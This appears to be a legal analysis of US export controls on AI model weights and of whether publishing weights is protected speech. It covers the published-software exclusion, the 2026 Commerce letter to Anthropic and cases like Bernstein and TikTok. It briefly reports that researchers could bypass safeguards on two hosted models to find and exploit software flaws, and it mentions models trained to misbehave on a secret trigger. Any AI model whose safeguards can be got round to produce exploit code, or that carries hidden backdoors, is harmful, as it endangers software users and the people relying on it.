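The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. "Technology" here means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. The EAR apply to items in the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and some foreign items made with American technology. All of these are "subject to the EAR", but most can be exported without a license.

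Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what they intend to use it for. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a control number, and classes everything else subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) as "EAR99". An EAR99 item can go to most customers abroad without a licence, but exports to an embargoed country, a company on the Entity List such as Zhipu, or a buyer who the exporter knows will use the item in a weapons programme are restricted. The bureau will tell a company whether a planned transaction needs a licence, but its answer does not commit it to granting one.

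An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. If an American laboratory shows controlled technology or source code to an engineer from India who is in the United States on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, called a "deemed export". Showing it to a US citizen or permanent resident is not a deemed export. The semiconductor industry association SEMI (2026) warns its members that a deemed export can occur through a telephone call, a demonstration, a training session or a factory tour.

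### Four ways to release a model

Under 15 CFR 734.7, unclassified software or technology is "published", and so not subject to the EAR, once it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* gives examples including open libraries, subscriptions that anyone can buy, and posting on websites available to the public.

A free download under MIT or Apache 2.0 easily fits this definition because anyone can fetch the files and pass them on. An American company needs an export licence to send Zhipu even an EAR99 file, but it needs none if it posts weights publicly and Zhipu downloads them.

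Releases under click-through licences, which users must accept before they download, probably fit the definition too. Its examples include paid subscriptions, so a step before access does not by itself make a release private, as long as anyone can take it. The licence terms are more of a problem. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* concluded that whether an open-weight model counted as published would depend on its licence. Gemma is a borderline case, because anyone who redistributes it must also pass on Google's use limits. A developer can argue that this duty regulates what people do with the model and leaves them free to spread it. The bureau could answer that a duty to bind the next recipient itself restricts dissemination.

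If the developer approves each request by hand, the release probably falls outside the definition. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* advises its researchers that a public website must have "no access controls". A form that automatically approves everyone is closer to a click-through licence, but a developer that turns people away has not made the model available to the public. The model can still become available without restriction later if the licence allows redistribution and an approved user posts a copy openly. A leak is harder to classify, because the definition does not require the owner to be the one who makes the material available.

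A licence that forbids redistribution conflicts with the definition's wording, even if anyone can download the weights for free. The developer can still argue that "restrictions upon its further dissemination" cannot include every ordinary copyright restriction, because journals and library books count as published although copyright forbids readers to reproduce them. A contract that forbids each user to share the files goes further than ordinary copyright, so a developer that wants to rely on the exclusion should not use one.

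The exclusion covers only what the developer released. If the example company fine-tunes Kimi K2 and keeps the result to itself, the new weights are not published. They are subject to the EAR, most likely as EAR99, and the company would need an export licence to send them to Zhipu or to a customer in an embargoed country. (Downloading Kimi K2 in the first place was an import, which these rules do not cover.)

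### The control on closed weights, 2025 to 2026

For 22 months the list of sensitive items included an entry for model weights, numbered 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created the entry in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of a larger rule on AI chips. It covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, a count the bureau used as a rough measure of capability. Exporting these weights to any country required a licence. The bureau would refuse applications by default, except for exports to 18 allied countries, and companies based in those countries could often receive weights without a licence.

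The entry exempted published weights. The bureau explained that it knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations and thought the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. It also valued what small companies and independent safety researchers could do with open weights. It concluded that "for now" the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence outweighed the risks, and promised to keep watching. So the bureau presented the exemption as a policy choice it could revisit, and seems to have assumed that it could require a licence for publication.

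The entry also did not cover closed models less capable than the most advanced published model, on the reasoning that nobody would have a reason to steal them. Improvements in open models would therefore have released some closed models from control, and the text did not require the open model to be American.

The rule needed a separate test for closed models that a company had built from open ones. Such a model stayed exempt if the extra training was small enough. The limit was the higher of a fixed number of operations and 25 per cent of the operations associated with the most advanced published model. The bureau's explanation of the rule gives the fixed number as 2×10^25, but Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives 2.5×10^25. With Perkins Coie's figure, the calculation runs as follows:

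| Operations used for the most advanced open model | 25 per cent of that | Fixed number | Limit on extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^25 | 1.25×10^25 | 2.5×10^25 | 2.5×10^25 |
| 2×10^26 | 5×10^25 | 2.5×10^25 | 5×10^25 |

The percentage limit is larger than the fixed one once the open model exceeds 10^26 operations. Below that point, the limit had little practical effect on anyone who started from the leading open model. A company that added 3×10^25 operations to a model of 5×10^25 would exceed the limit, but its total of 8×10^25 would still be under the 10^26 at which the control began. If the open model had used 2×10^26 operations, already above that threshold, a company that kept its version private would have stayed exempt after adding 4×10^25 operations but needed a licence for most exports after adding 6×10^25.

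Hardly anyone had to do this calculation. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and officials were told not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The rule legally remained in force, although some accounts treat the announcement as its end. Pillsbury said companies were left to decide for themselves how much risk to take. The rule formally ended on 19 November 2026, when the new rule on overseas data centres removed 4E091 and most of the rest, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

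Since then the bureau has not written a control number specifically for model weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the bureau could create one through 0Y521, a holding category for items that the list does not yet cover. A listing would not by itself control published weights, because adding a number to the list does not bring material outside the EAR back under it.

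### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department can also control an item without listing it, by sending one company an is-informed letter saying that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. It does not publish the letters, and they often come before a public rule.

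On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent one to Anthropic about two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, another US company had told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic regarded the reported weaknesses as minor and also present in other models.

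The letter required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. According to Khawam, Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

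Commerce relied on two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Congress expected an interagency process with public comment to identify those technologies first, so a company that receives such a letter can ask whether that happened. The second, section 744.22 of the EAR, deals with exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found it odd to use a provision about particular countries against every foreign national. Mayer Brown considered the worldwide scope unprecedented but accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services a factual basis.

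The larger dispute is over whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question and gets an answer. Under the EAR, showing someone technology counts as an export only if it is a "release", which must reveal the technology itself. A user of Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. *Harvard Law Review* cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that theoretical or potential access is not a release. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside export control. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

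Distillation is the best argument for Commerce's position, because it lets a foreign user copy part of a model's abilities without holding the weights. *Harvard Law Review* responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering compiled software. An engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the compiled version, yet the EAR do not treat giving the compiled version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The reply is persuasive under the existing text of the EAR, but it depends on extraction being laborious, and distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code.

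The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that individual answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. This theory might justify stopping a model from giving certain answers, but it is a poor justification for a letter that covered all answers from two named models.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

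These arguments help an open-weight developer less than they help Anthropic. Sending someone the weights hands over the whole model, and *Harvard Law Review* accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology. The developer therefore has to rely on publication, which Anthropic would have had trouble doing. *Harvard Law Review* calls the published-software exclusion a plausible way for the company to avoid export control, but the public had received only the models' answers and could not download the weights.

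### What a letter could do before and after a release

Suppose Commerce had sent its letter to an American developer a week before the developer planned to post a model's weights. The weights would still be on private servers and subject to the EAR, so the letter could require a licence for sending them abroad or giving them to foreign employees. The developer would then have to argue that posting the weights publicly needs no licence, even though sending them to one foreigner does.

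That view has support in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under an older question-and-answer section (*15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*), a researcher could send a paper to a foreign journal without a licence because the EAR did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". The current definition of publication also lists posting on a public website as an example, and it does not require prior permission.

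The wording has become less helpful, though. The 2001 version, reproduced in COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), excluded software that "will be published" as well as software already public. The current definition covers what "has been made available". It still protects work that someone intends to make public and submits to a journal, an open conference or researchers doing fundamental research, but uploading files to a hub does not obviously count as any of these.

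On balance the developer has the better reading, because nobody abroad receives the weights until the act that makes them public. It would be a brave company that tested this. A wilful violation of ECRA carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of a million dollars, so a developer that receives a letter will probably postpone the release and negotiate. Users might never learn why the model did not appear. (A developer could also argue that an order not to publish is an unconstitutional prior restraint.)

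Some developers take on export-control risk before release day without noticing. Privately giving cloud providers the weights early, so that they can offer the model at launch, is not publication, and neither is uploading the weights to a hidden page on a hub. Sending an early copy to a foreign provider is an export, and sharing it with that provider's staff in the United States may be a deemed export.

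A letter sent after the release can restrict much less, because section 744.22 lets Commerce impose a licence requirement on items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not. Deleting the developer's own page does not bring the weights back under control, at least while other people still offer the files without restriction. A company that already has a copy can keep and run it, and the letter is addressed to someone else.

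Commerce could still use a letter to block the next version, the developer's private fine-tunes and any technical help that involves unpublished know-how. It could also try to apply the theory of access it used against Anthropic to the developer's hosted service, even though the model's weights are public. That case would be even weaker than the one against Anthropic, because a foreigner could download the same model that the letter stopped them from querying.

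Commerce could also use section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts what Americans may do to support foreign military intelligence services and weapons programmes, even when the items involved are outside the EAR. It could in theory warn a US hub that serving a model to a named foreign agency counts as support. The section suits known users and purposes better than anonymous public downloads, but Commerce used a provision with the same limitation against every foreign user of Fable 5.

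### Whether the agency can narrow the exclusion

The definition of "published" comes from the bureau's regulations, not from ECRA. The bureau rewrote much of the surrounding text in its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). It can quickly amend the definition again because ECRA exempts export rules from the usual requirement of advance notice and public comment. The bureau relied on that exemption when it issued the 2025 rule on weights.

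ECRA has one limit that could protect some published material. Section 4813(b) of title 50 bars Commerce from using its export powers on items that the main US emergency-powers statute exempts, including "informational materials". *Harvard Law Review* describes this as a limit that the EAR lack, which is true of the sanctions rules it discusses but overlooks section 4813(b). The protection is uncertain because no court has decided whether weights are informational materials, and the exemption has its own exceptions.

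The bureau has already narrowed the definition twice, first for encryption software. When President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's control to Commerce's in 1996, the government kept encryption software under control even if it was public. A note in the regulations still explains that the software is controlled for its "functional capacity" and not for any informational value. The EAR covered encryption source code on a disk but not the same code printed in a book. Programmers challenged these controls in court as restrictions on speech, and the government relaxed them starting in 2000.

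The remaining restrictions on published encryption software are mild. Published source code is now outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but if it uses non-standard cryptography, its publisher must email its web address to the Bureau of Industry and Security and the National Security Agency. The compiled program is outside the EAR only if its source code meets these conditions.

The second exception covers files for making guns. A file that is ready to go into a 3D printer or machine tool to produce a firearm or its frame stays under control even if anyone can download it. The exception does not cover drawings that a person would still have to interpret. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) contains only the encryption exception, and the bureau added this exception in January 2020.

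Both exceptions could serve as templates for an exception covering weights, because they depend on what a file does when a machine runs it. People don't read a file of weights for information, and the bureau's 2025 rule describes weights as the part a model needs to produce meaningful output. The case against such an exception is that researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and the definition already lists computer-readable datasets and algorithms among the forms that knowledge can take.

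A weights exception could be as light as the present encryption rule, with a developer perhaps having to send the bureau a link and some test results. It could also follow the 1996 rule and require a licence for every posting above some level of capability. In that case, copies of covered models already in circulation would become subject to the EAR again. The example company could continue to run its copy, since domestic use is not an export, but it might need a licence before a foreign engineer on its staff could handle the files. A public mirror would have to keep foreigners out. Anthropic could not do that at short notice, although it has accounts and payment details for its customers, and a website that serves anonymous downloads would probably have to take the files down.

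### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU

Most Western export lists follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries, including the United States but not China, agree on which dual-use items to control. The agreement is not legally binding, and each country puts the controls into its own law. The European Union lists the controlled items in Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, and the United Kingdom kept similar wording when it left the EU.

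The Wassenaar and EU lists both open with general notes that exempt software and technology "in the public domain", meaning material that someone has made available without restrictions on its further dissemination. This is almost the same as the American definition and has nothing to do with expired copyright.

Under the lists, copyright restrictions do not take material out of the public domain in this sense, a point the American text leaves open. This helps a developer in the EU whose licence limits copying. The rule may not fully cover weights, because if copyright does not protect them, a ban on sharing them comes from the contract alone.

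The European and American rules also differ on encryption. The public-domain exemption in the notes covers encryption, unlike their second exemption, which is for software on general retail sale. A European programmer who posts encryption source code therefore does not have to send the email that American rules require.

European developers can still receive something like an is-informed letter. The public-domain notes are part of the list of controlled items, but Article 4 of the regulation lets a national authority require authorisation for unlisted items by informing the exporter that they may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Article 9 also lets member states add their own controls for reasons of public security or human rights. The notes do not expressly limit either power. A French authority worried about an unreleased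 Mistral model could try to use either power, although Article 4 concerns particular uses and destinations and would be awkward to apply to a public release.

No single agency can change the European notes the way the bureau can change section 734.7. A change to the Wassenaar text needs the agreement of all its members, and the EU changes its annex through the Commission, subject to objection by the Parliament and the member states. These procedures do not fully protect an American model on a European server, because the EAR still apply to American items abroad and can require a licence to move them between foreign countries. If the bureau narrowed its definition, the operator of a mirror in Frankfurt could comply with EU export law and still break American law each time the mirror served Llama to someone outside Germany.

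## Whether distributing weights is protected speech

If the Commerce Department narrowed its definition of published software, or Congress passed a law against open-weight models, developers and users could challenge the measure under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The amendment binds the states and every branch of the federal government but not private companies, so it cannot help users if a hosting site deletes a model on its own initiative.

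The Supreme Court has never decided whether software counts as speech, and no court appears to have decided whether model weights do. Lawyers on both sides rely on cases about encryption, DVDs and 3D-printed guns.

### The questions a court would ask

A judge would first ask whether the law restricts speech at all. Under the Constitution, speech includes films, music and some conduct, such as burning a flag in protest. If a law restricts only ordinary conduct, the government needs just a rational reason for it and nearly always wins.

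If the law restricts speech, the judge asks whether the restriction depends on what people say. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, give the example of a state banning pictures of cannabis in public service announcements. That law is content-based, so it must pass strict scrutiny. The state must have a compelling interest and restrict almost no more speech than that interest requires. A ban on all televised announcements after 10 p.m. would be content-neutral and would face intermediate scrutiny. The state would need an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, could not restrict much more speech than necessary, and would have to leave people other ways to communicate. Courts use much the same test for laws that regulate what a thing does and burden expression only as a side effect.

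The judge also asks whether the law is a prior restraint, meaning that it stops people before they speak. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. The judge then considers whether the government has enough evidence to meet the test.

Laws often survive intermediate scrutiny and seldom survive strict scrutiny. Much of the argument about weights is therefore about which test applies.

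### What courts have decided about code

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish either the program or the paper describing it. He sued in 1995 and won. The district court held that source code, the text a programmer writes, is speech, and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint. It also suggested that the First Amendment covers object code, the ones and zeros that a compiler makes from source code.

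A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed with Bernstein in May 1999 but limited its ruling to source code, which cryptographers use to explain ideas much as economists use graphs. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences, faced no firm deadline and were not subject to judicial review. The panel expressly left open whether object code is protected, as Rozenshtein (2024) notes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Mark and Scher write, less accurately, that the panel denied protection to object code.

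On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the panel's opinion, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and decided to rehear the case with a larger group of judges (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, order by Chief Judge Hug, 1999). The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the larger group never ruled. The opinion therefore binds no court, although programmers cite the case more often than any other for the idea that code is speech. Lawyers can still point to its reasoning, which other judges have found persuasive.

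*Junger v. Daley* (2000) binds courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing the code but required a licence for the electronic version. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court sent the case back because the export rules had changed, so it never decided whether the licensing requirement was lawful.

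In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that computer programs can be speech but upheld an order that barred Eric Corley from posting or linking to one. Corley ran a hacker magazine whose website offered DeCSS, a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs. Film studios sued under a statute that forbids trafficking in such tools. The court found that the statute was aimed at what DeCSS did when someone ran it, so it applied intermediate scrutiny. The decision binds courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

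By the time of the trial, other websites had copied DeCSS widely, and Corley's side argued that an order against one publisher would be futile. The trial judge said this troubled him but issued the order anyway. A hub ordered to remove a model could make the same argument about mirrors, but it might fail, as it did in *Corley*.

The longest-running litigation is over gun files. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files from which a 3D printer can make a working plastic pistol. The State Department ordered it to take them down in 2013, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the government's restrictions during the lawsuit, without deciding whether the files were speech. The two sides settled in 2018. According to Courthouse News Service's *Third Circuit backs New Jersey’s crackdown on 3D-printed gun code* (2026), New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action in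 July 2018 if the company kept publishing the files for the state's residents. The state then made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a licensed gun manufacturer.

In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the Third Circuit ruled for New Jersey on 12 February 2026. In the opinion, Krause (2026) acknowledged that the question was new to the court and accepted that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but did not treat all code as speech. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint "failed to plead any of these indicia of expressiveness", as quoted by Bearing Arms (2026), a gun-rights site. According to Bloomberg Law's *NJ Ghost Gun Design Ban Upheld in Coding-as-Speech Case* (2026), the company had left out details the judges needed to decide whether its code qualified for protection.

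Anyone who challenges a law on model weights in New Jersey, Pennsylvania or Delaware should therefore say in the complaint what the files communicate, who reads them and how. This is harder for weights than for gun design files, which an engineer can open to look at the part.

The Third Circuit refused a rehearing on 10 April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Its *Petition and Appendix* (2026) argues that the appeals courts now disagree, and asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". In September the Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). The order shows some interest but doesn't commit the justices to hearing the case. If they hear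 it, their answer could also settle much of the argument about weights.

### The argument that weights are function

Rozenshtein argues that weights resemble object code, which most courts have avoided calling speech. He prints the source code of a toy model beside a sample of weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert learns nothing from reading the weights, which people share so that a machine can run them.

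He argues that a file isn't speech just because it teaches people something about itself. He borrows a reply to *Junger* from the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand someone the padlock. Robbing a bank would likewise teach people about bank robbery, so if teaching in this way made something speech, the First Amendment would cover everything.

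Another Second Circuit case supports this side. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the court refused to protect a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The company had marketed it as a system to follow mechanically, without judgment. A computer running inference follows the weights even more mechanically.

Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also conclude in *Securing the Weights* that publishing weights is conduct. They add that security researchers treat weights as valuable operational assets that someone might steal. This does little to support the constitutional argument, since thieves also want unreleased films and unpublished manuscripts, and both are plainly speech.

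### The argument that language models are pure speech

Paradis (2024) makes the opposing case in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He argues that the comparison with object code starts from a technical mistake, because computer science distinguishes a program's instructions from the data they work on, and weights are data. In a language model, the weights represent a huge collection of human writing, which is the most ordinary kind of speech.

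Developers choose what writing to train a model on and how much each source should count, and these choices show in the model's output. Paradis gives the example of two models, one trained only on transcripts from Fox News and the other only on transcripts from MSNBC, which would answer the same questions very differently. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it presents a curated collection of other people's speech, even if algorithms do the sorting. On this view, a law aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models restricts pure speech and must pass strict scrutiny.

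Paradis doesn't think it matters that nobody can read weights. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc or the raw numbers in a digital photograph either. Instrumental music has no meaning anyone could put into words, and the First Amendment still protects it.

A compact disc is an imperfect comparison for model weights. A disc holds a song that a musician recorded for people to hear, and every player produces that same song. A language model can produce countless texts, many of which contradict each other, and its developer has not seen most of them. Paradis concedes the difference but replies that the Supreme Court has never limited strict scrutiny to speech with a definite message. That is a fair reading of the cases, but none involved a file that could produce almost any message.

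His use of *NetChoice* has a similar gap. A platform's feed shows people the posts the platform has selected, but a model's weights do not normally show anyone the training texts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the First Amendment analysis might change if a platform's owners left the choices to an AI system.

But Paradis has found a real difficulty for the other side, because the raw output of a seismograph is also unreadable, and Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment may protect scientific data. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated pharmacies' records of what doctors prescribed as speech when it reviewed a Vermont law restricting their sale. Rozenshtein answers that weights are different because people mainly use them to make a machine do something. This makes protection depend on the purpose of a release. A small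 model that a laboratory publishes with a paper, so that others can examine how it represents grammar, has a good claim to be scientific data, and a much stronger one than a trillion-parameter model that a company publishes for use in commercial products.

Mark and Scher distinguish a model's algorithms from its weights. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, because engineers write them in readable languages, discuss them and teach them to students. They compare weights to the structural plans of a skyscraper, which convey information between builders but whose purpose is to keep the building standing. Paradis reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He expects courts to protect algorithms less than weights because algorithms are instructions, and judges have long allowed governments to punish people who distribute instructions for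 tax evasion or making illegal drugs.

If developers could publish only what Mark and Scher expect the courts to protect, they could release inference code but not the model weights it needs to run. The later version of their paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, is more cautious. According to its abstract, the First Amendment "may provide some degree of protection" for algorithms or outputs.

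The speech argument can also conflict with the copyright argument. An archive that defends its mirror against a developer's copyright claim will want to argue that no human wrote the weights, but if the government later bans the mirror, the archive will want to argue that the weights are human expression. It could avoid the conflict by relying on the rights of the model's users.

### Protection for outputs and for tools

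Users' rights begin with a model's outputs, which the law professor Peter Salib argues are not protected speech because no protected speaker is communicating through them. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which he wrote with Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein for Lawfare, uses the example of ChatGPT, which can describe how the western corn rootworm mates, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably have nothing to say. Developers build these systems to go beyond what they or their users know.

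Mark and Scher disagree in cases where a person uses the model to say something. Someone who asks a model to draft a campaign leaflet is speaking through it, just as a company speaks when it pays for a political advertisement. The text remains the user's speech even if the model expresses the idea badly.

In a 2026 paper for TechFreedom, a technology policy group, Corbin Barthold goes further, arguing that model outputs are information and that the public has a constitutional right to receive them, whoever or whatever wrote them. But people also learn from many things that are not speech. Mark and Scher give the example of a falling tree, which does not speak just because someone hears the crash.

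Salib argues that models still have some protection, because the First Amendment also limits laws that restrict listening or the tools people use to speak and listen. Courts apply a weaker test to those laws. His example of such a tool is the loudspeaker. Another example is the paper and ink used by newspapers, which are not speech themselves, but in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on them.

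Rozenshtein similarly concedes that a restriction on weights might violate users' rights. He compares it to a ban on a video game, which a government could not impose even if the First Amendment does not protect the object code on the disc. He thinks this will rarely matter, because most people use closed models or reach a model through the cloud and don't need the weights.

This reply is weaker for open-weight models. A company can use a Chinese model through an American provider without having the weights, but it loses the model if the law stops the provider from obtaining them. A hosted service also can't replace a local copy for a hospital or law firm that refuses to send its files to anyone else's server.

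For a user, the argument about tools is probably the safest one to make, because it does not require a court to decide that a list of numbers is speech. What it secures is limited. Salib and his co-authors applied intermediate scrutiny to California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers of the largest models either certify that these lacked certain catastrophic capabilities or take precautions against their use. They concluded that the state would win even if the bill kept some models off the market. They compared it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry summer, which is lawful although protesters cannot burn effigies until it ends. Their example of a rule that would fail was one under which officials rejected every safety certificate without reading it. (The governor vetoed the bill, so no court tested the argument.)

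### Foreign models and the right to receive them

Moonshot and DeepSeek probably cannot bring a First Amendment claim. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the amendment. An American hub or user would have to sue instead and rely on its own right to distribute or receive the model.

*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is the best precedent for such a claim. A 1962 statute required the Post Office to hold certain mail from abroad that it judged to be "communist political propaganda" unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont sued after the Post Office detained a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him. The Court struck down the statute without dissent. Returning a card took little effort, but people might hesitate to tell the government that they wanted communist literature, and the Court held that the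 government could not require them to do so.

Sixty years later the Court was far more deferential in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had made it unlawful for app stores and hosting companies to distribute or support TikTok in the US unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. It found the law content-neutral because the government justified it as a way to keep China from obtaining personal data on 170 million American users. It applied intermediate scrutiny, deferred substantially to Congress's judgment about a national-security threat, and unanimously upheld the law.

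Masnick (2026), a critic of both measures, wrote in July that the arguments for restricting Chinese models were nearly identical to those used against TikTok.

The main reason for the decision in *TikTok* was that the app sends data to the company that runs it. That reason does not apply to open weights, though, because a file of weights on an American server sends nothing to Moonshot. It does apply to Moonshot's own hosted service.

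The government would need other reasons for restricting the weights. It could argue that a developer might have trained the model to write insecure code, or to misbehave when given a secret phrase. A judge would probably treat that as a concern about the model's function and defer to the government if the evidence were reasonable. The government could also argue that the model spreads Chinese propaganda. Mark and Scher note that DeepSeek's R1 refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. But a law that protects Americans from a foreign government's opinions is very close to the one struck down in *Lamont*, and the Court in *TikTok* deliberately did not rely on the government's similar argument about manipulated content.

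### Permits and prior restraint

Suppose a court did treat weights as speech. It would then look hard at any law that made developers ask before publishing.

The strictest rules apply when the government tries to stop a particular publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that a court could forbid publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage." Mark and Scher treat this standard as the Court's rule, but it comes from a separate opinion that only one other justice joined. Lawyers still use it because the Court's own opinion was only three paragraphs long.

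The government did temporarily win one such case. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret as soon as it is created. A federal judge in Wisconsin found that publication could cause irreparable harm and forbade it. Six months later a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, the appeal ended without a ruling, and the magazine ran the article.

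*The Progressive* is the best precedent for stopping the release of a dangerous model, but it is weak because it is a single trial judge's ruling that no higher court reviewed. The government also had decades of evidence about what hydrogen bombs do, whereas it would have to predict the harm from an unreleased model. The order became pointless once someone else had published the information, and an order against distributing a model would be equally pointless if a working mirror existed.

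Courts are more tolerant of permit systems, if the procedure is fair. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without doing so, and the state prosecuted him although it admitted that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the system gave the censors too much power to delay. From *Freedman* and later cases, Mark and Scher draw four safeguards:

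- The law must set clear standards for granting or refusing a permit.
- Officials must decide quickly.
- The applicant must be able to go to court.
- The government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

A content-neutral permit system, such as one for rallies in a park, does not need all of these. But under the Supreme Court's decision in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it still needs standards definite enough for a court to check whether officials followed them.

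A licence requirement under the present export statute, the 2018 Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), would do badly on this test. ECRA exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, and the absence of review was one of the defects the *Bernstein* panel found in the encryption rules. Commerce could add deadlines by regulation, but it could not authorise judicial review that Congress had withheld. A developer could still bring a constitutional claim.

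In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but proposes that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections. This is sensible advice for legislators because deadlines and court review would burden the government little if weights turn out not to be speech, while a court could strike down the whole law for lacking them if weights are speech. Developers would also benefit, since a permit office with no deadline can block a model by not answering.

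### Three invented statutes

No American statute yet restricts publishing or possessing weights in general, so the three statutes below are hypothetical. The first requires developers to get a federal permit before publishing a model that scores above a set level in government tests of biological and cyber capability. The second bars American hubs and cloud providers from hosting models from listed countries. The third makes it a crime to knowingly possess the weights of any model on a government list.

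| Statute | Who would sue | Prior restraint, if weights are speech | What people could still do lawfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit to publish | The developer, or people who want the model | Yes | Use the model through the developer's own service; use weights that are already public |
| Ban on hosting | American hubs, cloud providers and users | Probably not: courts mostly reserve the term for permits and orders | Run a copy on their own machines; download from a site abroad |
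| Crime of possession | Anyone who has the file | No, because it punishes people afterwards | Nothing with that model in the US, since a hosting provider also has to possess it |

The permit should easily survive a First Amendment challenge if weights are only functional. If they are speech, the government would cite *Corley* and argue for intermediate scrutiny because its tests measure what a model can do. The developer would answer that a biological test consists of questions and written answers, so the law restricts models based on the subjects they can write about. Mark and Scher think a court might well accept this argument and apply strict scrutiny.

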